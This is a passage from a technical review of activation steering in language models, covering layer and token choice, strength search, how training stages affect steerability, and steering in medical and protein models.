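Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for content other than the concept. With γ = 0.7, the part perpendicular to the concept vector can be only 71 percent as long as the original activation when β = 1, but 86 percent as long when β = 1.2. However, the next layer rescales its input before using it, so the rescaled values are the same for any β. β instead changes the weight of the steered activation relative to the outputs that later layers add to it. A longer activation may therefore help because the disturbed outputs of those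 layers count for less. Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and the two researchers steered at only one depth, three quarters of the way through each model.

### Which layers respond

The effect of an early push can fade over the many layers that follow, while a late push leaves few layers to process the change. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that adding a probe's weights at a single layer did not change the model's behaviour, and probes at later layers showed that the effect had faded after a few layers. Pushing at a range of layers made the effect last to the output.

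Choosing the layer where a probe works best is a poor way to decide where to steer, as Billa also found. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared probing and steering for emotions in three models that accept text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes were most accurate at the last of 28 layers, but steering worked best seven layers earlier. The best steering layer was ten layers before the best probing layer in the second model and nine layers after it in the third. In all three models, the best steering layer was between 48 and 74 percent of the way through the network.

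Their headline result is that steering at the middle layers was 26 times as effective as steering at the best probing layer, but this compares four middle layers with one late layer. When only one layer was steered at a time, the probability of joy rose by 0.15 at the middle layer and 0.02 at the late layer, about a sevenfold difference, and both 95 percent intervals include zero. A larger sweep supports this ordering, with a rise of 0.19 at the same middle layer. The third model adds little evidence that the same range of layers works across models, because even steering four layers barely affected its output.

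Srivastav swept the full depth of six models and found no layer that always worked best for changing the output language. In the 24-layer Qwen3.5-2B, pushing from English to Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23, while English to Spanish worked in layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21. On Qwen3.5-9B, 83 percent of outputs across the sweep were successful and not highly repetitive when the push was from Chinese to English, compared with 7 percent in the other direction. In all six models, strong pushes caused failures in the late layers, typically from about three quarters of the way through.

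The shift that an ordinary instruction causes in a model's activations may help to locate a good layer for steering. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how much each layer contributes to this shift. For eight of nine combinations of model and personality trait, the layer that other researchers had already chosen for steering was the last one with a large contribution or the one after it.

### Which tokens to push

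The usable strength also depends on how many tokens receive the push. Gao and colleagues set these maximum values of α for their experiments with difference-of-means vectors:

| Tokens steered | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |

A strength that is far too high when applied to every token may therefore be reasonable when applied to one. The limit for all output tokens is at least ten times the limit for all prompt tokens, perhaps because steering the whole prompt damages the model's representation of the question.

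In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last prompt token, or that token and the next four, and then let the model continue without intervention. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to general knowledge or mathematics. In one example, steering the last prompt token towards refusal made the answer begin with "Sorry", and the model went on to refuse the request. Steering at the start also changed how models formatted their final answers to mathematics problems, even after a long stretch of unsteered reasoning.

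Later tokens can be affected in two ways. Attention carries information from the steered token to them, and the words already written influence what follows. The experiments don't show which matters more. For the attention route, Zhu and Zhu derive how strong a push at one token must be to replace a push of strength λ at several:

single-token strength = λ × (attention to all the steered tokens) / (attention to the one token)

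If 40 percent of a later token's attention goes to the steered tokens together and 10 percent goes to the chosen one, a push on the chosen token alone must be four times as strong to match their combined effect. Of the strengths tested on OLMo 3 7B, this one gave the closest match between attention outputs, but it may not produce the best text.

The advantage of short pushes may be smaller than it appears. For ordinary additive steering, Zhu and Zhu chose among only four strengths, each ten times the last. If steering every token works only within a narrow range of strengths, they could have missed it.

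### What a failed attempt shows

Finding a good combination of layer and strength can take a lot of work, because there are dozens of layers and many possible strengths, and each trial requires generating and grading a new set of answers. Robertson and colleagues argue that this search is often the main obstacle. They think a single vector that works usually exists, but that for some concepts it works only at a few layers and within a narrow range of strengths.

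Their guide to the right layers is a form of directional agreement. At each layer, they take the difference vectors from the last prompt token and average the cosine over all pairs:

alignment = average of cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Measuring each layer's alignment requires no steering, and the search then covers only the 15 layers with the highest alignment. For 20 concepts on three models, the number of trials needed to reach 95 percent of the best score found in a run fell from 13.7 to 8.2, a reduction of 39.8 percent. The best score hardly changed on average, but it fell noticeably for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points out of 100. Since the comparison was with a search over all layers, some of the reduction may come from having fewer layers to search. A search over 15 middle layers would be a useful control.

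Fan and colleagues instead reduce the computation each trial needs. They trained a classifier to predict from the first six generated tokens whether an answer would be understeered, successful or oversteered, then generated full answers only at the most promising strengths. This method found a successful strength about 98 percent as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11 percent as many tokens.

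The token from which researchers compute the vector can matter even more than the layer. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, used a benchmark of 512 concepts in five groups. They computed vectors from prompts with and without an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage". Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which introduce the assistant's turn. These are an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. The percentage of concepts they could steer on Llama-3.1-8B depended heavily on which of the four they used:

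| Concepts | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Line break | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 75 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 73 |
| Love of a place | 77 | 7 | 20 | 23 | 78 |
| Personas | 46 | 25 | 63 | 33 | 63 |
| Experts | 36 | 14 | 55 | 34 | 79 |
| Moods | 73 | 79 | 99 | 97 | 99 |
| Average | 61 | 27 | 49 | 40 | 78 |

Earlier work on this benchmark used the closing marker throughout. The last column shows the results of choosing, at each layer, the token that attends most to the instruction. Picking the best fixed token for each group would give much of the same improvement, with an average of 73.5 percent.

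Davarmanesh and colleagues then changed the training labels, which are usually 1 for every prompt with the instruction and 0 for every prompt without it. An instruction about fear of snakes should affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to "What color is the sky?", so they replaced the label 1 with a measure of the chosen token's attention to the instruction. The complete method steered about 95 percent of the concepts, compared with under 50 percent for earlier methods.

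A researcher who used only the closing marker would have concluded that nine out of ten fears were unsteerable. Taking the vector from a token two places earlier made about three quarters of them steerable in the same model. A failed attempt is therefore evidence that one combination of vector, layer, strength and tokens doesn't work, but only weak evidence that the concept can't be steered.

The 95 percent figure covers five groups of concepts, all of which a short instruction can evoke. They include no surface features and no skills such as medical reasoning, so the figure doesn't show that nearly everything is steerable. It also isn't comparable to the much lower rates that Fan and colleagues found, because this method adds vectors to most of the model's layers, while they used one layer and counted results at every strength.

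Some differences between concepts also remain after a long search. As the variance analysis by Robertson and colleagues suggested, concepts whose direction changes more from question to question tended to reach lower best scores. They also took more trials to steer (correlation of 0.44). When a concept still responds poorly after a search over layers, strengths, tokens and ways of computing the vector, a limit in how the model represents it becomes a more plausible explanation.

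## How further training changes what can be steered

How a model represents a concept depends on its training, so a steering vector that works on one version of a model may do little on another. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Instruction tuning then trains the base model on requests paired with good answers. Some developers also fine-tune the model on a single subject or task. Further training can make a concept harder to steer or much easier, depending on the kind of training.

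### When concepts become steerable during pretraining

In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) steered checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Their main model was Crystal, an open model with about seven billion parameters. Base models are poor at conversation (one answered an insult by describing a band's new album), so the researchers gave every checkpoint the same short round of training on dialogues before steering it.

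They built vectors for six emotions from pairs of short scenarios, such as receiving an unexpected compliment (happiness) and watching someone cut in line (anger). Each prompt ended by asking for the intensity of the emotion. They subtracted one activation from the other at the last token, normalised the differences, and took their first principal component as the vector v. To follow the vector through training, they used a measure called the ID score, short for Intervention Detector:

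ID score = h · v

This is the score of a new scenario's activation h along v. It requires no steering, so calculating it for every layer and checkpoint takes little compute.

The scores for anger looked like noise until 48 percent of the way through pretraining. After 68 percent, they exceeded 0.8 in the higher layers. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about the same point, and then its effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and less strongly. Being able to express a concept isn't enough to make it steerable, since the model could write angrily when prompted before steering could make it write that way.

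The difference vectors may explain this. Early in pretraining, their first principal component accounted for about as much variance as each of the next few, so the pairs shared no clear direction. By the end, it accounted for far more than any other component. A vector from an early checkpoint is therefore mostly noise, even if the model already has some representation of the emotion.

She and colleagues also steered towards correct answers on four sets of multiple-choice questions. At early checkpoints this lowered accuracy, and later it raised it:

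| Question set | Steering starts to help | Largest jump in ID score between layers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 65% of pretraining | 63% |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 90% | 93% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 99% | 99% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science) | 98% | 100% |

The two columns agree closely, but the last two rows are weak evidence because any measure that grows throughout training will peak at the end, whether or not it is related to steering.

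The exact timing is also uncertain because of how She and colleagues set the steering strength. They report that the best strength was about 10 for Crystal and about 3 for Amber, another open model of similar size, although their description of the method gives 40 for all experiments. They did not investigate why the two models differed, but a likely reason is that their activations differ in length, so the same strength would push Amber harder. Activations may also change in length during pretraining, in which case a fixed strength would have a different effect at each checkpoint. The ID score also depends on activation length, because its formula doesn't divide by the length of h.

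The sudden rise at 68 percent may partly reflect a threshold in how the model responds to steering. When She and colleagues steered the finished chat model towards happiness at strength 40, adding the vector to the last seven layers hardly changed its answer, but adding it to the last eleven made the answer exuberant. Because the response can change this abruptly, a vector that improved gradually during training could seem to start working suddenly.

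### Why instruction-tuned models resist

Steerability does not always increase with training. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were harder to steer than their base versions. They compared both versions of four models, Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3 with 3 billion.

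They tested three steering methods. One adds vectors from probes to the attention outputs, and another adds a difference of means there. The third, Linear AcT, learns a linear map that moves the activations of texts without the concept towards those of texts with it. They compared these methods with prompting and LoRA fine-tuning.

The main task was to introduce one of 60 concepts, such as carrots, bicycles or mathematics, into answers to generic prompts like "Tell a story". Each method learned the concept from 400 sentences about it. Another language model graded the answers on AxBench's three scales. Its concept and fluency grades agreed reasonably well with human ratings of 1,200 answers.

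On base models, steering often introduced the concept but damaged the text. Linear AcT made SmolLM3 repeat "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot." On instruction-tuned models, steering barely raised the concept score. Most answers were fluent and followed the prompt, but they didn't reflect the concept and were indistinguishable from unsteered ones. Prompting and LoRA introduced concepts better than steering did, with less damage to fluency.

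By contrast, when Macocco and colleagues tried to remove a concept, using prompts designed to provoke toxic text, steering reduced toxicity at least mildly even in instruction-tuned models. All three steering methods removed toxicity better than prompting or LoRA.

The study also casts doubt on perplexity as a measure of fluency. Across 48 combinations of model and method, its correlation with graded fluency was zero. A sentence that only repeated "carrot" had a perplexity of 4.3, while the well-formed question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had one of 50.3. A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. Checking for damage only with perplexity can therefore miss the repetition that strong steering tends to cause.

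Macocco and colleagues say little about why instruction tuning makes models resist steering. Steering was also less effective on larger Qwen3 models, which they suggest may have stronger biases that are harder to change. Instruction tuning could have a similar effect, since it trains a model to follow the request.

A simpler possibility is that the push was too weak for the tuned models. Fan and colleagues call fluent answers that lack the concept "understeered", and such answers usually mean that the push can be stronger. One could test this by scaling the push to the length of the activations in both versions and raising it until the text broke down. Instruction tuning doesn't prevent all steering, because Tan and colleagues steered two chat models towards many behaviours, although unreliably.

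Instruction tuning may also lower the starting probability of off-topic words. Suppose steering multiplies the odds of "carrot" by 20. If the word starts at 1 percent, it rises to 17 percent, but if it starts at 0.01 percent, it reaches only 0.2 percent. This would also explain why instruction tuning weakened removal less, since toxic words are already fairly probable after a prompt meant to provoke them. The study doesn't report these starting probabilities, so the explanation is untested.

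Four models from two families are also a small sample. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

Further training can also weaken a vector's effect without changing the vector. *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?* shows this with steering built into a model's weights, for example by storing the vector in a layer's bias, a list of numbers that the layer always adds. The study steered five instruction-tuned models this way to refuse less or answer more briefly, then trained them further. The new behaviour lasted unless the training data contradicted it. But even where the old behaviour largely came back, training had reversed less than 2 percent of the change to the weights. The rest of the model had apparently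 learned to compensate for the vector. If instruction tuning does something similar, a concept could become less steerable even if its direction stays the same.

### When steering suppresses the wrong outputs

Steering a fine-tuned model may also change the wrong outputs. Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steered pretrained and fine-tuned models away from social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype.

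Raedler and colleagues warn that an overall score can hide this difference. An invented example with 100 test sentences shows how:

| Completions | Before steering | Pretrained, steered | Fine-tuned, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Not stereotyped | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| Unrelated | 15 | 15 | 5 |

If the score is the number of completions that are relevant and free of stereotypes, it rises from 35 to 45 in both models, even though only the pretrained model has become less biased.

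They propose that this happens because fine-tuning makes the activations more anisotropic, meaning more concentrated along a few directions. Unrelated behaviours would then share more of the same directions, so steering one would also change the others.

This explanation works only if fine-tuning creates the unevenness by changing how activations vary from text to text. If fine-tuning instead adds the same vector to every activation, all activations point in more similar directions, but the added vector cancels when a researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's. A difference-of-means vector would then be no more entangled than before. Raedler and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis.

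### The constant shift left by narrow fine-tuning

Some kinds of fine-tuning add nearly the same vector to every activation, and this vector is very effective for steering. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models made by fine-tuning seven original models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on narrow data. Twenty had learned invented facts from synthetic documents, such as false advice about baking cakes. Others had learned to give harmful advice, play a game with a secret word, or express a love of cats.

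Minder and colleagues ran each model and its original on the same 10,000 web texts, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference at the middle layer:

shift = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

This average shift clearly reflected the subject of the training data, though it should have been close to zero or meaningless if fine-tuning affected only relevant inputs. Adding a multiple of the shift to the fine-tuned model's activations steered its answers to ordinary requests toward that subject. The multiple used was the largest that kept the text coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained on risky financial advice promoted high-growth stocks, and the cat-loving model wrote about cat coffee. Across the models tested, the steered text closely resembled the training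 data in content and format.

They also asked an AI agent based on GPT-5 to work out what each model had learned. The agent identified at least the broad subject for 91 percent of the models when it had the steering results, a list of tokens associated with the shift, and five questions to the models. An agent without the steering results or the token list did so for 39 percent, even with 50 questions.

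Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. When every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time, even in text about other things. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the shift with the original model's component. Predictions on the training documents got worse for all three models. On ordinary web text, predictions improved for two of the models, as expected if the shift was harmful outside the training data. Predictions from the third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse, but they also got worse when components along unrelated directions were replaced.

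Those unrelated directions are a stricter control than random vectors because each is the difference between two of the original model's activations on chat data. Replacing components along these directions had almost no effect on the other two models.

More varied training data weakens the shift. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten training documents reduced it substantially, and with two web texts per training document, steered text was about as similar to the training data as unsteered text was. However, adding web text also made the models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, learn the invented facts less well.

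Ordinary chat tuning left little or no detectable trace of this kind, probably because its data covers many subjects. It doesn't teach the model to represent any single topic all the time, so steering has no such shift to amplify.

### Why a steerable concept can have a small variance share

A concept that is present in every activation accounts for almost none of the variance, because variance measures only how activations differ. Narrow fine-tuning can therefore make a concept easy to steer while its share of the variance stays small or even falls.

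Suppose that, before fine-tuning, texts about baking score 2 units higher than other texts along the baking direction. Fine-tuning then raises all the scores, but raises those of other texts slightly more. As in the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, everything else adds a variance of 4,096:

| | Other texts | Texts about baking | Gap | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.02% |
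| Fine-tuned model | 10 | 11 | 1 | 0.006% |

A researcher who has only the fine-tuned model would compare texts about baking with other texts. This recovers the gap of 1 but not the shift of 10, which cancels in the subtraction. With 100 unpaired texts of each kind, the sampling error would be about nine times as long as the gap, so the vector would be nearly useless and baking would look unsteerable.

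Comparing the two models on the same texts gives a far better vector. As with matched pairs of texts, most of the other variation cancels, while the shift of 10 remains. The pairing makes the shift's direction easy to find, although the shift would account for only about 0.6 percent of the variance even in a pool with equal numbers of activations from each model.

Even an accurate vector is effective only if later layers respond to it. They probably do here, because fine-tuning adjusted the shift and the later layers together to make the training documents more probable. The replacement test supports this, since removing the shift made predictions on those documents worse. The shift may also raise the starting probability of words about baking, in which case a further push has more effect. Instruction tuning may do the reverse to "carrot".

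It is still unknown how much easier fine-tuning makes steering. In their main experiments, Minder and colleagues steered only the fine-tuned models, so the results don't show how well the same vector would have worked before fine-tuning. Adding the vector to both versions at the same relative strength would measure the difference.

### Models with built-in concept directions

Developers can build a concept's direction into a model instead of searching for it after training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters. It starts from a block of 64 masked tokens and replaces them with text in any order.

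Between the last layer and the output matrix, Steerling-8B has a concept module that rewrites the final activation as a sum:

activation = known concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

The known part is the sum Σ kᵢKᵢ, where Kᵢ is a learned vector for concept i and kᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the concept is present. Madsen and colleagues compiled more than 33,000 concepts and trained a separate model to label the pretraining text with them. During pretraining, Steerling-8B learned to predict both these labels and the masked tokens. The unlabelled concepts capture what the labels miss, and another training objective discourages them from overlapping with the known ones.

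Because the output matrix is linear, each concept's contribution to each logit is exact. To steer, Madsen and colleagues add a concept's vector at the masked tokens, from a chosen layer onwards. They set the strength separately for each concept:

strength = τ / (largest logit increase from a push of length 1)

If a unit push raises the most affected token's logit by 0.5 and the target τ is 10, the strength is 20. Setting the strength this way makes the largest direct effect on any token the same for every concept.

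The exact logits also show that steering away from a concept has a side effect. Subtracting the concept's vector lowers the logits of tokens the vector promotes, but it also raises the logits of tokens the vector suppresses. For a concept about academic and commercial publishing, this raised the logits of unrelated tokens such as "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore adjust the logits only for tokens that the concept promotes.

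After pretraining, Steerling-8B was not easy to steer, even though its vectors were known and its output was exactly linear. For 72 random concepts, steering scored 1.07 out of 2 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while prompting scored 0.91 and 1.59. For roughly a third of concepts, mainly rarer ones, the concept module did not register the added vector at any strength.

Linearity is guaranteed only from the concept module to the logits. Steering adds the vector in earlier layers, and pretraining had not trained the layers in between to pass it on. Madsen and colleagues likewise conclude that the model had no way to respond to a vector that never appeared during training.

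Their remedy was to train the model to be steered. In four short phases, they added concept vectors at tokens that express the concept. They trained the concept module to register the concept and the output to favour words typical of it. The main benefit was less damage to the text. In a test with and without these phases, quality rose from 0.99 to 1.14, while the concept score rose only from 1.21 to 1.24. Scores on five general benchmarks hardly changed.

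The full model went through these phases at the start of a longer second round of training. The table shows its scores at each stage, along with the measured dependence between known and unlabelled concepts, where lower is better:

| Stage | Concept | Quality | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.91 |
| After the second round | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.55 |
| After instruction tuning | not reported | not reported | 2.86 |

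The design adds little to the model's size, since the concept module holds about 4 percent of the parameters. To estimate its effect on performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They found a small, roughly fixed difference in how fast the models improved with computing power, and no penalty that grew with scale.

On seven general benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent before instruction tuning, compared with 48.2 for Llama 2 7B, 60.0 for Llama 3 8B and 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B. Those models used at least twice as much computing power and are not diffusion models, so the gaps don't isolate the effect of the concept module.

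The labelled concepts also don't explain everything the model does. After the second round, labelled and unlabelled concepts together accounted for about 88 percent of the size of the contributions to the logits. Some of that 88 percent comes from unlabelled concepts, which a user can steer only after working out what they represent.

Instruction tuning nearly doubled the dependence between known and unlabelled concepts, although the concepts' share of the output rose slightly. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts appear differently in conversations than in ordinary text. Raedler and colleagues' explanation would predict this increase in dependence, but the result comes from one model with an unusual design. Steering the instruction-tuned version on the same 72 concepts would show whether the greater dependence makes its answers less clean, and whether a model trained to be steered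 still becomes resistant to steering.

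## Models built for one domain

A hospital might choose a model trained mainly on medical text, and a drug company might choose one trained only on proteins. Such models may also be easier to steer within their domain. The hypothesis is that they devote more of their representation to that domain's concepts, which increases each concept's variance share and so makes steering cleaner.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
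|---|---|
| The domain model devotes more of its representation to the domain | Activations of the domain model and its general parent on the same texts |
| Each concept has a larger variance share | The share of the same concept in both models, from the same labelled texts |
| Steering is cleaner as a result | The same intervention in both models at the same relative strength, with tests for side effects, and better results where the share has grown more |

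No study seems to have measured a concept's share of variance in both a domain model and a general one and also steered both models. The full chain of reasoning is therefore inferred from separate pieces of evidence.

Representing a domain in more detail doesn't guarantee each concept in it a larger share of the variance. Suppose heart disease accounts for 4 of the 400 units of variance in a general model's representations of a set of clinical notes, or 1 percent. If medical training doubles the distance between notes with and without heart disease and changes nothing else, those 4 units become 16, because variance grows with the square of distance, and the share rises to 3.9 percent. But a medical model also has to distinguish infections, fractures and hundreds of other conditions. If training doubles all the distances, the share stays at 1 percent.

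A larger variance share also matters less when there are many examples. By the earlier rule for sampling error, a vector computed from 250 notes of each kind has a cosine of 0.91 with the true direction when the share is 1 percent, and 0.98 when it is 3.9 percent. Training can also make a concept easy to steer without raising its variance share, as happens in narrow fine-tuning.

### What domain training changes inside a model

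In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) compared three medical models with general models from the same families, eight models in all. They ran each model on 100 million tokens of medical articles and counted an MLP neuron as active when its value was above zero. Within a family, the proportion of active neurons at each layer was similar, and mostly the same neurons were active. They had expected more active neurons in the medical models.

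This is evidence against a large reallocation, but the count is crude. A neuron could be active equally often in both models while its activity differs more between heart disease and lung disease in the medical model. That would raise the variance share without changing the count.

General models also distinguish domains before any specialised training. In *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025) measured how widely the entries of an activation spread at each layer. In four general models, this spread differed between questions about mathematics, medicine, law and the humanities. Fine-tuning two of the models left the differences largely unchanged. However, the experiment did not measure how models separate concepts within medicine, which is a medical model's main task.

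In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) studied how continued pretraining on mathematics, code or other domains changes a model's weights. They used singular value decomposition, which describes a weight matrix as a set of directions and the factor by which it stretches each one. The training changed mainly the directions and left the stretching factors almost the same. The variance of the activations could still change, because it depends on how these directions line up with the activations that reach the matrix.

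Specialised training does not always improve a representation. *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* (2025) compared versions of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, and found improvements in some cases and losses in others. When the training text matched the test, combining general and specialised text produced the largest improvements.

### Steering diagnoses in medical and general models

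The closest available test of the hypothesis is *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026), a study of hospital discharge summaries. Medical coders had labelled each summary with diagnosis codes from ICD-9, a standard classification of diseases. The researchers grouped the main diagnoses into 17 chapters, such as circulatory and respiratory disease, and asked 11 open models, three of them with medical training, to pick the right chapter by letter.

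To build a vector for a chapter, they passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder and averaged the resulting features over the chapter's notes. They subtracted the average over all other notes and converted the difference back into an activation. They then added this vector at the last token of the prompt. They tried every layer and ten strengths, chose the best combination on half of the notes, and measured the effect on the other half.

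Steering towards the correct chapter raised the average probability of its letter in all 11 models, by between 0.001 and 0.078. For two general Gemma models, the 95 percent interval includes zero. As a control, Vaidyanathan and colleagues added random directions of the same length and subtracted their effect. These are the results for each medical model and its closest general relative:

| Model | Probability before steering | Rise | Rise beyond random directions |
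|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base (general) | 0.376 | 0.069 | 0.044 |
| II-Medical-8B (medical) | 0.111 | 0.078 | 0.064 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it (general) | 0.443 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| MedGemma-4B-it (medical) | 0.483 | 0.006 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it (general) | 0.553 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it (medical) | 0.496 | 0.019 | 0.025 |

The medical model responded more strongly in two pairs and less strongly in the third. The comparisons weren't clean, but even if they had been, this result would only weakly support the hypothesis.

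II-Medical-8B gave the same letter for about 98 percent of the notes, so its accuracy was barely above chance, even though its activations just before the answer separated the chapters very clearly. Steering may therefore have corrected a fault in how the model answers, which the general model didn't have. The same fault makes it harder to interpret another apparent advantage of II-Medical-8B. An ordinary difference-of-means vector at strength 100 raised the correct letter's probability by 0.049 in II-Medical-8B and lowered it by 0.159 in Qwen3-8B-Base, but the two models were steered at different layers.

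For the two MedGemma models, the researchers used sparse autoencoders trained on general Gemma models. They suspect this explains the negative value in the table, and it could have weakened the vectors for both medical models.

The steering strengths are also hard to compare. At the layers used in a later experiment, the typical distance between chapters was about 667 units in Gemma-3-4B-it and 18 in Qwen3-8B-Base. A push of 100 units is 15 percent of that distance in Gemma, while a push of 30 is 1.7 times that distance in Qwen. The effects on Gemma may be small just because the push was too weak.

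Qwen3-8B-Base shows the inverted U claimed for every model, with the effect rising and then falling as strength increases. At one layer, strengths of 3, 10, 30 and 100 raised the probability by 0.006, 0.017, 0.038 and 0.003. But for seven of the 11 models, including all three medical ones, the best setting used the highest strength tested, so any fall at the layer used in that setting would lie beyond the tested range.

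As printed in the paper, the prompt pairs most chapter names with the wrong ICD-9 codes. For example, it lists circulatory disease as 460–519, which are the codes for respiratory disease. If the models received this version, knowing the correct codes could have led them to the wrong letter, and medical models may know those codes better than general models do.

The detection results don't suggest that medical training gave the chapters a larger share of the variance, though the scores don't measure that share. On new notes, the best single feature for each chapter had an average detection score of 0.881 in both II-Medical-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base. When whole chapter vectors were tested on discharge summaries, the medical model scored 0.69 and the general model 0.79. On text from patients' questions, the medical model scored 0.65 and the general model 0.63.

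Vaidyanathan and colleagues also steered three general models as the models wrote diagnoses in free text. Steering towards the correct chapter produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred notes, and steering towards a wrong one made the answers worse. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the reported totals imply that steering corrected 46 answers and made 28 correct ones wrong. This is a better balance than in Liu's attempts to correct medical reasoning, but here the vector itself carried information about the right answer. A hospital might have such information, for instance from the patient's department. The experiment included no medical models, so it can't show whether they respond more cleanly to steering when writing free text.

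### General models have domain-specific directions too

A general model may already use separate directions for each domain. Sakata, Ito and colleagues found evidence of this in four general models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, 2026). They studied hierarchies of locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For example, Paris belongs to France, and dolphins belong to the cetaceans.

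For a prompt such as "Paris is part of", they used a linear map to approximate how the activation for "Paris" at an earlier layer determines the activation for "France" at a later one. They computed the map by averaging the model's derivatives over many examples. Running it backwards turns each parent category, such as France, into a vector that they can compare with, or add to, the activation for "Paris".

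They tested these vectors in two ways. For reading, they checked whether the correct parent's vector gave the highest score. For intervention, they subtracted the "France" vector from the activation for "Paris" at every layer, added the "Germany" vector, and checked whether Germany became more probable than France. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rates depended on how widely they shared each map:

| Maps learned | Reading | Intervention |
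|---|---|---|
| One for all domains and levels | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| One per level of the hierarchy | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| One per domain | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| One per domain and level | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Replacing the single map with one per domain improved reading by 0.06 and intervention by 0.15. When Sakata and colleagues learned a map in one domain and applied it in another, reading still worked for many pairs of domains, but interventions succeeded much less often, and almost never for some pairs. Interventions of the same size in random directions succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time even within a domain, so size doesn't explain the successes.

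A general model can look hard to steer in medicine because the researcher computed the steering vector from other kinds of text. A researcher who compared that result with a medical model steered by a vector from medical text would credit the model's medical training with an advantage that came from the text used to compute the vector.

Steering towards truthful answers gave a similar result. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, most directions specific to one kind of text made a general model more truthful on factual questions, while a direction shared across domains made it less truthful. But a direction specific to sycophancy reduced truthfulness even more than the shared one. The helpful directions probably worked because they matched the test questions, since being specific to a domain wasn't enough.

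*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) proposes learning a direction that a concept shares across several settings, and a separate correction for each setting. Applying this method to a medical model and its parent could show whether training had strengthened the concept everywhere or only in clinical text.

Even a single entry of a general model's activation can show specialisation. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) describes one in Llama-3.1-8B that responds to words such as "cell" and "fermentation". Biological terms were the largest group among the tokens it responded to, but they made up only 33 percent.

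Interventions also work better in some domains than in others within the same model. For research topics, reading succeeded 53 to 69 percent of the time across the four models, but intervention only 12 to 19 percent. For organisms in Qwen3-14B, reading succeeded 80 percent of the time and intervention 12 percent. Mathematics also seems to be readable but hard to steer, since Gangloff's mathematical concept vectors hardly promoted the concepts' names. If domain training makes steering cleaner, it has to do more than make the domain's concepts readable, because they often already are.

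### Protein language models

Protein models are the most specialised language models that researchers have steered. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so researchers can write it as a string of letters from a 20-letter alphabet. ESM-2, a widely used protein model, learned to fill in hidden letters in natural proteins. To generate a new protein, researchers usually start from an existing one, hide some of its letters, have the model replace them, and repeat.

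Huang, Zhu and colleagues were the first to apply activation steering to protein language models (*Steering Protein Language Models*, 2025). They computed difference-of-means vectors from 100 proteins with a desired property and 100 without it. They added these vectors at every layer except the input, then rescaled each activation to its original length. All the proteins resembled lysozyme, an enzyme that breaks down bacterial cell walls.

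| Model | Heat tolerance before (°C) | After steering | Solubility before | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | 56.5 | 82.2 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| ESM3 | 55.2 | 82.1 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| ProLLaMA | 56.2 | 67.7 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

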